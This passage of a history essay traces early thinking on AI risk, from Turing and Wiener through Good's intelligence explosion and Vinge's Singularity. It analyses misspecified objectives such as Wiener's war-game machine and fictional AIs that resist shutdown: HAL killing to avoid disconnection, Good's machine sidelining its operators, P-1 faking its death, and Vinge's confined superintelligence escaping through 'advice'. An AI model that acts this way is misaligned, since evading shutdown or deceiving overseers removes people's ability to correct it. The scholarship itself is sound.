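Turing's reasons don't fully support this conclusion. A clerk can be far cleverer than the owner of a firm and never take it over. Turing did not explain what the machines would aim at, or how a machine with a typewriter and no hands would come to run anything. *Erewhon* doesn't supply the missing explanation, because Butler's machines gain power mainly through people's dependence on them, while Turing's gain it through intelligence. Although Turing did not make the point, the two keys do suggest where a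 bad aim might come from. A machine that learns to pursue whatever has accompanied pleasure could learn to pursue the wrong thing, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests.

The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on 15 May 1951. In it, Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines under control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should "as a species ...". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was nearer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

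Turing mentioned the off switch only in passing. He did not ask whether a clever machine might prevent people from using it, or whether people who relied on the machine would be willing to turn it off. The harm he described in this talk is to our pride, and it would happen even if the switch worked. He therefore left open here whether machines would take control, though in the other talk he expected them to.

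### Warning or satire

Read literally, Turing was warning that machines would one day rule us, and AI risk researchers still cite him. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), for example, cites both the May talk and a 1960 paper by Wiener. Turing scholars have often taken the warning less seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot found "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though she thought the humour had a serious edge.

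Gonçalves reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who use their position to protect themselves. Turing had been making fun of them for years. In the 1947 lecture he predicted that the "masters" who programmed computers would resist when a machine could do their jobs, and would defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he wrote that one reason people denied that machines could be intelligent was that they were unwilling to admit humanity could have rivals, and he remarked that intellectual people had more to lose. In the talk that cites *Erewhon*, he predicted opposition from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job". On this reading, Turing looked forward to machines that would take over intellectual work and so spread power more evenly.

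Gonçalves thinks Turing was serious about the machines being possible. Turing had listed abilities that people said no machine could have, such as falling in love and telling right from wrong, and called them "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". A Cambridge friend remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

The satirical reading explains the remarks about intellectuals, which a literal reading has to treat as asides. It is less convincing about the May talk, because Turing wrote there that we should feel humbled "as a species", which includes people with no professional position to defend. The hope for a fairer distribution of power is also largely Gonçalves's reconstruction, since Turing did not state it in the passages quoted. Tone of voice might have helped to decide between the readings, but according to IEEE Spectrum's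 *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* only transcripts of the talks survive, and these seem insufficient to settle the matter. On both readings, Turing thought machines could surpass people, and the difference is whether this troubled him.

Turing's debt to Butler is easier to establish. He listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his youth, and thought it had "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. Her guess, made after his death, is still unusually direct testimony that a novel about machines helped lead a scientist to work on them.

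### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener taught at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. By 1949 he was worried about learning machines. In a passage that Vice quotes, he wrote that each degree of independence we give them is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Wiener (1960) made his fullest argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which begins by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He complained that people who believed this had dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity, which Wiener, like Turing, thought relevant.

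Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts), which Arthur Samuel had written at the computer company IBM. A program of this kind gives each possible move a score. It multiplies features of the resulting position, such as how many squares the player commands, by fixed weights and adds up the results. After a number of games it checks which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses, and adopts those instead. In his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) Wiener gave 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and number of pieces. With two invented moves, the change looks like this:

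| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 10:3:2 | Score at 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 37 | 39 |
| Move B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 35 | 42 |

The machine plays move A with the first weights and move B with the second. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose the new ones, and may not know that the machine now plays B. According to Wiener, such programs could beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play.

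Wiener's second argument is that a machine may act so fast that we understand what it did only when it is too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because they cannot sense the position of their limbs.

He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner is ruined because he finds out too late, not because the factory is superhumanly fast, so Wiener's argument also covers slow machines that nobody is watching properly.

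If a machine may find strategies we did not foresee, and we may be unable to correct it in time, a great deal depends on the aim we give it at the start. Wiener wrote that in that case we had better be sure this aim is the one we really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's argument connects unintended aims with loss of control. The disaster he describes requires both a wrong purpose and a failure to intervene, because a bad aim that somebody can see and correct is only a nuisance. The machine does not have to be cleverer than people in general or have a will of its own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses similar elements, but defines misalignment as arising when either the objectives are wrong or the human knows less than the machine.

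Wiener had another reason to doubt that people would stay in charge. He wrote that we want a slave to be intelligent enough to help us and also to do as we wish, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman master. This argument is weaker than the one about time, because the philosopher had wishes of his own before anybody enslaved him, whereas a machine need not have any.

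### Winning on points

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything its makers cared about, including the nation's survival.

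A simple scoring system shows how this could happen, though Wiener gave none himself. Suppose the machine gains a point for each enemy missile base it destroys and loses a point for each of its own bases that the enemy destroys. It scores 0 if it holds fire, but if it strikes first, it destroys 90 bases, loses 60, and wins with 30 points. The enemy's reply also destroys fifty cities, but the score does not count them. Over thousands of practice games, the machine learns to strike first, which is the better choice under the scoring its makers gave it.

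The makers could subtract a point for each city. The same strike would then score −20, and the machine would not launch it. But a different strike that spared the cities and ruined the harvest would score 30 again. Each correction covers only a harm that somebody has thought of, and the machine is likely to find the omissions because it searches for whatever scores best.

In most trades, people would discover such omissions through experience. Wiener pointed out in 1964 that nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody was expert enough to check the rules. He added that armies' war games had always been behind the times. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the superpowers were "toying with the idea" of handing the decision to a learning machine, but he had no evidence that either was doing so.

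### The sorcerer's apprentice and the fisherman

Wiener illustrated the argument with fables, in the 1960 paper and at greater length in *God and Golem, Inc.* The golem hardly appears in the book. Wiener mentions Rabbi Loew once, and on the last page calls the machine "the modern counterpart" of the rabbi's golem. He relies more on stories about magic to make his argument.

Wiener took the sorcerer's apprentice from Goethe's ballad of 1797. A lazy apprentice uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water, cannot recall the words that stop it, and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Goethe's source was *The Lover of Lies* by Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century CE, in which an Egyptian magician's companion enchants a pestle. Lucian's version is more than a thousand years older than Rabbi Loew, so Goethe did not need the golem legend as a source.

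The apprentice's order is reasonable except that it has no stopping point. A spell would stop the broom, but he does not know it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look it up in his master's library, he might have drowned first. This is the simplest form of the argument about time. The tale does not illustrate anything about learning, since the broom carries water in the most obvious way and the boy can see at once what is going wrong. Wiener also left out the episode that would have helped him most, in which the apprentice attacks the water-carrier with an axe and ends up with two of them, as happens in both Lucian and Goethe.

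By 1964 the comparison was familiar enough to appear in a business magazine. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a report for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

In a tale from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar sealed by King Solomon and releases a jinni who has sworn, after centuries of waiting, to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman pretends not to believe that the jinni could fit in the jar. When the jinni climbs back in to prove it, the fisherman shuts the lid. The story appears in the oldest substantial manuscript of the collection, from the fourteenth or fifteenth century.

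In 1960 Wiener listed the tale of the fisherman and the jinni among stories in which magic is "literal-minded", but it doesn't fit, because the fisherman gives no order and the jinni has a grudge. The tale illustrates the danger of releasing something powerful without knowing its intentions, which is closer to Victor Frankenstein's worry than to Wiener's. It also suggests that one can trick a dangerous being back into its container, but Wiener's argument gives no grounds for that hope. In Wiener's version the fisherman throws the jar into the sea and lives happily ever after, whereas in the *Nights* he lets the jinni out again in exchange for a promise, which the jinni keeps.

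### The monkey's paw and King Midas

"The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, fits Wiener's purpose much better. A soldier back from India gives an elderly couple a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where their son works comes to the house and tells them that machinery has killed their son. The firm admits no responsibility but offers them £200. The couple then wish their son alive again. When something knocks at the door in the night, the last wish sends it away.

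Jacobs was reworking an old comic plot. In a verse tale Charles Perrault published in 1693, a woodcutter wastes his first wish on a sausage, angrily uses his second to attach it to his wife's nose, and needs his third to remove it. In both stories, the third wish only undoes the second.

Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. The sorcerer's apprentice leaves out when to stop, and the father in "The Monkey's Paw" leaves out a more basic condition, that the money must not cost his son's life, because it seems too obvious to state. The list of such conditions has no obvious end, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky later took up in his writing about wishes.

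But the paw in Jacobs's story does more than grant wishes literally. A holy man put a spell on it to show that people who defy fate will suffer, and it grants a family's wish for £200 in one of the cruellest ways possible. A machine that wasn't designed to make people suffer would take whichever route best fitted its instructions, and that route would often be harmless. The story therefore shows why a wish can go wrong but exaggerates how often it would.

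King Midas is now the most popular of these figures in writing about AI, but Wiener did not use him in either work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of *TASRA*, calls the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective "the King Midas problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) pairs Midas with an imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It links both to reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole in its measure of success instead of doing what the measure was meant to reward.

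Aristotle used the already old story of Midas in the *Politics*, in the same book that mentions Homer's tripods, to argue that money cannot be true wealth if a man can have plenty of it and starve. The best-known ancient version is in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, from the early first century CE. Midas asks the god Bacchus, who owes him a favour, to make everything he touches turn to gold. His bread hardens and his wine becomes liquid metal. When he begs for relief, Bacchus tells him to wash in a river, which removes the gift. In the 1850s, Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns to gold in modern versions.

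The Midas story is a better analogy than the monkey's paw for a machine that faithfully carries out a bad instruction, because nobody in it wishes Midas harm. Bacchus is grateful to him and sorry that he did not choose better. Midas also gets his wish in full and is delighted at first, as the makers of the war machine might be while it was winning practice games. But Ovid's version leaves out the loss of control that made Wiener think a wrong purpose so dangerous. Midas notices the problem at dinner and asks Bacchus to reverse the wish, and Bacchus does.

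Wiener sometimes relied too heavily on stories. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he called legends and myths "the accumulated common sense of humanity" and took them as a warning about machines. But storytellers wrote about magic that grants wishes literally because it makes a good plot, so the stories are not evidence of how machines behave. His better reason for expecting machines to be literal came from the checkers program, which was designed only to win under the rules. That argument doesn't depend on the monkey's paw, though the story makes it easier to remember.

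More surprisingly, Wiener named Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* in the book but did not mention the robots' revolt. He cited the robots as examples of the subordinates a certain type of boss would love to have, ones who never answer back. Wiener called such people gadget worshippers and suspected that they wanted machines partly to shift the blame for terrible decisions.

### A handle to take hold of

Wiener also proposed that people keep the ability to intervene while a machine is running. He wrote that people normally get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, and that the danger is greatest when they cannot inspect a machine until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over if he found himself "driving smack into a tree".

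Wiener proposed that an expert human translator should teach a translation machine by criticising its work, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils, because nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation. He wanted doctors to stay involved in automated diagnosis for similar reasons. Developers now do something similar when they train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, though they did not necessarily get the idea from Wiener.

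Wiener was less impressed by "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. They guard against a danger that somebody has already understood. If the danger were "a remote but terminal one to the human race", he wrote, people might not recognise it until it was upon them. This remark extended his warnings from lost wars and bankrupt factories to human extinction, although he did not say how a machine might cause it.

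The hardest part of following Wiener's advice is knowing "the purpose which we really desire". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three difficulties: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and coping with a target that changes. Wiener partly recognized the third. He thought each generation would have to reconsider its aims, and gave the example of population growth, which had once been a blessing and now looked to him like a threat. But he usually wrote as if "we" had one purpose and only had to state it properly. In the war game, the generals and the people in the fifty cities might disagree about what counts as winning.

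### Samuel's refutation

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose as an early statement of the alignment problem. It also records that Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules.

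All of this could be true of the war machine. It had no will and did not malfunction; it scored points as its programmers had told it to. Its preference for striking first was a subsidiary intention that its learning procedure, written by the programmers, derived from the scoring system, and the country was destroyed anyway. Samuel showed that such an outcome would trace back to people's instructions, but Wiener's complaint was that people give instructions without foreseeing the consequences. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are what later writers call instrumental goals. He offered them as a comfort because they come from the programmer, but they are comforting only if the programmer can predict them.

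Samuel's checkers program is good evidence that a programmer often can't foresee what a program will do. Wiener argued in 1964 that Samuel should have beaten it easily if he had foreseen all of its habits, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener now accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's intelligence, and denied only that the designer had foreseen the results. This was more careful than his initial position in 1960. He also acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after a little more instruction.

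Samuel was still right about several things. A person can lose a board game to a computer and still control it, although Wiener had claimed in 1960 that the checkers programs "most definitely escape" from their makers' fully effective control. Samuel could have unplugged the machine in the middle of a move. His denial that the machine has a will is also a fair answer to the jinni, and to Wiener's remark in 1949 that we had no reason to expect the machines "to be well disposed to us". And by insisting that the intentions belong to the programmer, Samuel made it harder to blame the machine, which Wiener feared the gadget worshippers would do.

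Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the technology was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, Samuel drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier, calmer papers and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession" of the later ones. In the earlier paper, Wiener had concluded that the threat from machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion was still valid and that badly written rules for a war game would be a good example.

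## Machines that design better machines, 1959 to 1993

Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting its weights, but it could not rewrite the procedure that adjusted them. A machine that could design machines would not have that limit. John W. Campbell had been writing stories about such machines since 1932. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a theoretical reason to think they were possible.

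Von Neumann thought that only simple machines had to be more complicated than anything they made. The limit seems to apply to every machine that builds others, because the builder seems to need a plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. A car factory, for example, is more complicated than a car. But in a 1948 lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he argued that above a certain minimum level of complexity, automata could reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". In 1949 he added that above a "critical size" the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

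Living things are evidence of such a threshold, since simple cells have descendants as complicated as people. But evolution took billions of years to get that far, so a machine that crossed the threshold might still improve very slowly. Von Neumann was also describing complexity, not intelligence, and his automata need not understand what they build. I. J. Good supplied the missing step by arguing that a cleverer machine would be a better designer.

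### Good's argument from 1959 to 1970

According to Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, as the main statistician in a team led by Alan Turing. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. Good later traced his argument about machine design to a review he published in 1951 of a book by Douglas Hartree, the physicist whose complaint about "electronic brains" Turing had answered in 1947.

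The first full version of this idea comes at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a report on simple learning machines modelled on nerve cells. Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and used it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" had almost exactly that aim, and Good did not discuss how it might go wrong.

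Good's next paragraph is more original. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Von Neumann also used the phrase "critical size" in his 1949 lectures, but these were not published until 1966, and Good's references list a different von Neumann paper. Both men could have borrowed it from nuclear physics.

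In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained why he expected the last stage of developing an intelligent machine to be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million involved humans, so Good concluded that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as bright as a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

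*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known version of this argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

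The first part of this is reasonable, since a machine that is a better designer than the people who built it could presumably improve on their design. But an explosion also depends on how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to design, which the definition doesn't specify.

Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. The condition is an odd safeguard, because a machine that was not docile could give us instructions that did not work, and we might be unable to tell. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times an economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but he warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

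He also expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language. That describes the leading AI systems of 2026 quite well. He was less accurate when he suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons, and when he judged it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000.

Good found it curious that people made his point about the intelligence explosion "so seldom outside of science fiction". The record supports him, since the three earlier works he cited for it were all his own. Turing had expected machines to outstrip people by learning and by talking to each other, but he did not mention machines designing their successors in his 1951 talks. By 1932, the science fiction writers S. Fowler Wright and Campbell had both described machines that do so.

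Good named neither writer, but he mentioned a story, without giving its title, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He had given the same reply in 1962 to the worry that a machine might be selfish, without mentioning any story. Good had clearly read some science fiction and took it seriously, but in this argument he used it only as a source of an objection. There is no sign that he got the idea of the intelligence explosion from it.

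By 1970, Good was more concerned about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also answered those who planned to switch off the power. In his scenario, the machine recommends who should operate it, suggesting well-paid older men who will not worry about losing their jobs. It then replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

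People could refuse any of the early recommendations, but each looks harmless, and some look generous. Norbert Wiener worried that people might not know in time when to use the switch. In Good's scenario they may know, but the machine has chosen who stands next to the switch. Good did not explain why the machine would want to stay on. He concluded that people must watch its "motivation", as they should with politicians.

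Good thought that if machines replaced us and could not be conscious, the result would be a "zombie world" of zero value. George Eliot's narrator had found a similar prospect dismal, but Good preferred a zombie world to a society in which most people live in misery while a few live in pomp, because he thought such a society had negative value.

Good opened his 1965 paper by writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony, in which he said he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died.

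### When redesigns add up to an explosion

A simple model shows what the word "explosion" requires. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first n redesigns then take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years in total. This approaches four years as n grows, so infinitely many redesigns would fit into four years.

The time might halve because the designer keeps getting better. Let the length of a redesign be its difficulty divided by the machine's ability as a designer, and let every redesign double that ability. The result then depends on how quickly the difficulty grows:

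| Each redesign, compared with the last, is | First three redesigns take | Ten redesigns take |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | Just under 4 years |
| Twice as hard | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | 20 years |
| Three times as hard | 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years | About 227 years |

After ten redesigns the machine is 1,024 times as able in every row, but only the first row shows an explosion. That row assumes that machines get better at design faster than design gets harder. If the difficulty doubles along with the ability, each redesign takes as long as the last, and the machine keeps improving without an explosion.

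The explosion can also fail if the gains shrink. Suppose the redesigns keep getting faster, as in the first row, but the first doubles the machine's original ability and each later one adds half as much ability as the one before. Even infinitely many redesigns would only triple the original ability.

Machine tools are a real example of machines that help make better machines. In the blog post *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), the computer scientist Neil Lawrence describes how people used tools to make tools more precise than anything they could make by hand, and he sees nothing to fear in this. The example shows that self-improvement is often harmless, but it does not refute Good. A more precise lathe does not speed up the design of the next one, so human designers still set the pace, whereas Good's machine would replace them.

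In 1962 Good considered whether machines might reach a "ceiling" on intelligence and stop improving. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely but gave no detailed argument.

Nobody could carry out infinitely many redesigns, since building and testing a machine takes time. If each redesign took at least a month, the first five in the top row would still finish within four years, and after that there would be twelve a year. Good's own claim was closer to this, since by "explosive" he meant only far faster progress than had ever occurred in any science, which could be frightening even if it were finite.

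### Colossus, HAL and P-1

In 1962, Good also imagined that the first two machines would be American and Russian. They would meet at a "summit conference", perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. He cheerfully offered this as a possible route to world government, and wanted the United Nations to control the result.

In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer soon discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The machines ask to be linked. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it, and then rule the world together. Jones may have read Good, but the similarity between the novel and Good's ideas is not evidence that he did. Good had used a code-breaking machine called Colossus during the war, but the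 shared name is probably a coincidence, because the British government still kept that machine secret in 1966.

In Jones's novel, the Americans deliberately build Colossus so that it cannot be switched off. An off switch on a nuclear deterrent would tempt an enemy to reach it, so they seal the machine inside a mountain. Good's 1970 machine has to manoeuvre its operators away from the power supply, but Colossus's makers protect it from being switched off before it has any aims of its own.

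The rivalry also explains why people would build something so dangerous. C. Maxwell Cade made the same argument in nonfiction in 1966, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He wrote that a government would get worse advice if it limited what its machine could know, but would practically surrender the country to the machine if it did not. Cade thought a nation led by such a machine would dominate the others, so somebody would build one sooner or later. This argument requires only a machine good enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, not an intelligence explosion.

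In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, wrongly reports a fault in the ship's antenna. When the two waking astronauts plan to disconnect him, he kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. The film barely explains why he does this. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it, HAL's makers designed him to report the truth, but his superiors ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from the waking crew. The strain of this conflict causes his errors, and he kills because he fears disconnection.

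Asimov's robot Speedy was also caught between two rules, and the men on Mercury worked out what was wrong from his behaviour. The astronauts cannot do this with HAL, because one of his two conflicting orders requires him to keep the conflict secret. If his superiors had told the crew everything, HAL would have had nothing to hide. The surviving astronaut does eventually manage to switch HAL off, pulling out his memory units one at a time while HAL pleads with him.

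According to You On AI's *I. J. Good*, an online profile, Good advised Kubrick on supercomputers for the film, but the profile is weak evidence for how much his advice mattered. HAL never designs a better machine, so Good's most distinctive idea does not appear in the plot. Good's presence is clearer in Clarke's novel, which credits "Minsky and Good" with showing, in an imaginary 1980s, how neural networks could be generated automatically. This shows that Clarke knew of Good, but not that Good had anything to do with HAL's conflicting orders.

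In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the danger is a program that spreads across many ordinary computers, whereas Colossus is one large computer in a known place, even if nobody can get at it. P-1 learns to break into computers and later finds ways to make itself more intelligent. It tries to gain resources and protect itself, and it fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Switching off one machine does not stop it, and people who think the program is dead have no reason to look for the other machines it runs on.

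*AI Risk & Opportunity* credits Ryan with an early account of instrumental goals. P-1's original job was to spread, so its effort to take over more computers is a doubtful example of such a goal. Self-protection is a better example, since a deleted program cannot do any job. P-1's faked death is the most useful idea for later research, because if a program can fake its death, a quiet period after a failure does not prove that it is safe.

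John Brunner described a program that copies itself across a network before Ryan did, in the novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), and called it a worm. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, two researchers at Xerox, took the name from Brunner for programs they described in 1982, so the novel's influence on research is well documented in this case. They borrowed a word and an image, but their aim was to put idle computers to use.

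### Vinge and the unpredictable future

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, came to the idea of an intelligence explosion partly through a problem with his fiction. In his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a link to a computer makes a chimpanzee far more intelligent. Vinge later recalled proposing a sequel about a human with the same advantage. Campbell, who was still editing the magazine in which he had published Asimov and Williamson, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

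Vinge found ways around this difficulty in his fiction. In "True Names" (1981), a mysterious figure on a computer network turns out to be a program that has been hiding that it thinks too slowly to hold a normal conversation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote an afterword for the story. In the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow superintelligence only in the outer parts of the galaxy, so people elsewhere can have adventures that readers can follow. The novel begins with researchers who revive an ancient superintelligence and wrongly believe they have contained it.

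Vinge (1993) made the argument directly in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium sponsored by the American space agency NASA. It predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered four routes to superhuman intelligence: an intelligent computer, a network that "wakes up", people closely joined to computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

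Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a term he had already used in a 1983 magazine column. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that his colleague von Neumann had used the word in a conversation about progress so fast that human affairs as we know them "could not continue". Vinge quoted this but noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, while he himself considered an intellect greater than ours to be the essence of the Singularity.

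Vinge argued by analogy that the future would become unpredictable. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, so our models of the future would stop working. He added that science fiction writers had been the first to meet this problem, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set such changes millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon.

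The wall is good evidence that novels are difficult to write, but poor evidence about the future. A writer needs characters whose thoughts readers can follow, while a forecaster may only need to know the outcome. A chess beginner, for example, cannot predict a champion's moves but can safely predict that the champion will win.

Vinge thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, and that human-like minds might survive only as components of larger ones. He doubted that people could foresee such a world. Julius Lukasiewicz had expressed a similar doubt in 1974, when he wrote that a merely intelligent person was unlikely to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

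Vinge complained that Good had understood runaway machine improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool. The criticism is fair to Good's 1965 paper, the only one of his on the subject that Vinge cited. But Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and described a machine imprisoning its opponents in 1970, so the criticism is unfair to his work as a whole.

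The essay's other main claim is that confinement fails. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them with physical barriers or rules and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master took thirty seconds to read a message, the prisoner would have almost a year to plan the next one. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely, over time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

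Extra time does not guarantee an escape, since some prisons have no weakness to find. The argument is strongest when the masters act on what the prisoner tells them, and they have little reason to keep a superintelligence if they never do. Cade had described a similar dilemma about the information given to a machine. Vinge also considered this prisoner only weakly superhuman, because it is a human mind running faster. He doubted that a dog could reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years, and he expected a mind that was better in kind to be even harder to confine.

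Vinge thought that built-in rules like Asimov's laws, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. He rejected legal bans for the same reason, citing the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as an example. The ban in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* lasts for centuries, but the Erewhonians live behind mountains and have no competitors who keep their machines.

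Vinge's sources show how closely connected fiction and argument had become. Nine of the thirty entries in his bibliography are works of fiction, two of them his own. He used most of them as illustrations, but when he wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", he cited Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a story in which the world changes within hours. This used fiction as evidence, although Bear had chosen how fast the change in his story would happen.

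He was more careful about how the prediction might fail. He wrote that if designing better hardware became too complicated to automate, computers would stop improving in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. This is the case in the model where difficulty grows faster than ability, and readers could check whether computers did stop improving.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 did not come true. In late 2026, Vinge's window still has about four years to run.

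## Philosophers on machine minds and human extinction, 1950 to 1996

Good and Vinge worried about what machines might do. After Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, academic philosophers writing about machines mostly debated whether one could think, feel or deserve rights. In a largely separate debate, other philosophers, writing mainly about nuclear weapons and the power of technology, asked what people owe to future generations.

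### A robot called Oscar

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam came to the subject through science fiction. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) recalled a childhood spent reading about robots that fall in love, go mad or annoy people by being too helpful. He named no story, but the last kind sounds like Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". He asked whether real robots could be conscious, as fictional ones can be.

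He imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as a human. Oscar's inner states relate to each other, to his senses and to his behaviour as human beliefs, wishes and pains do, although he may have electronic switches instead of neurons.

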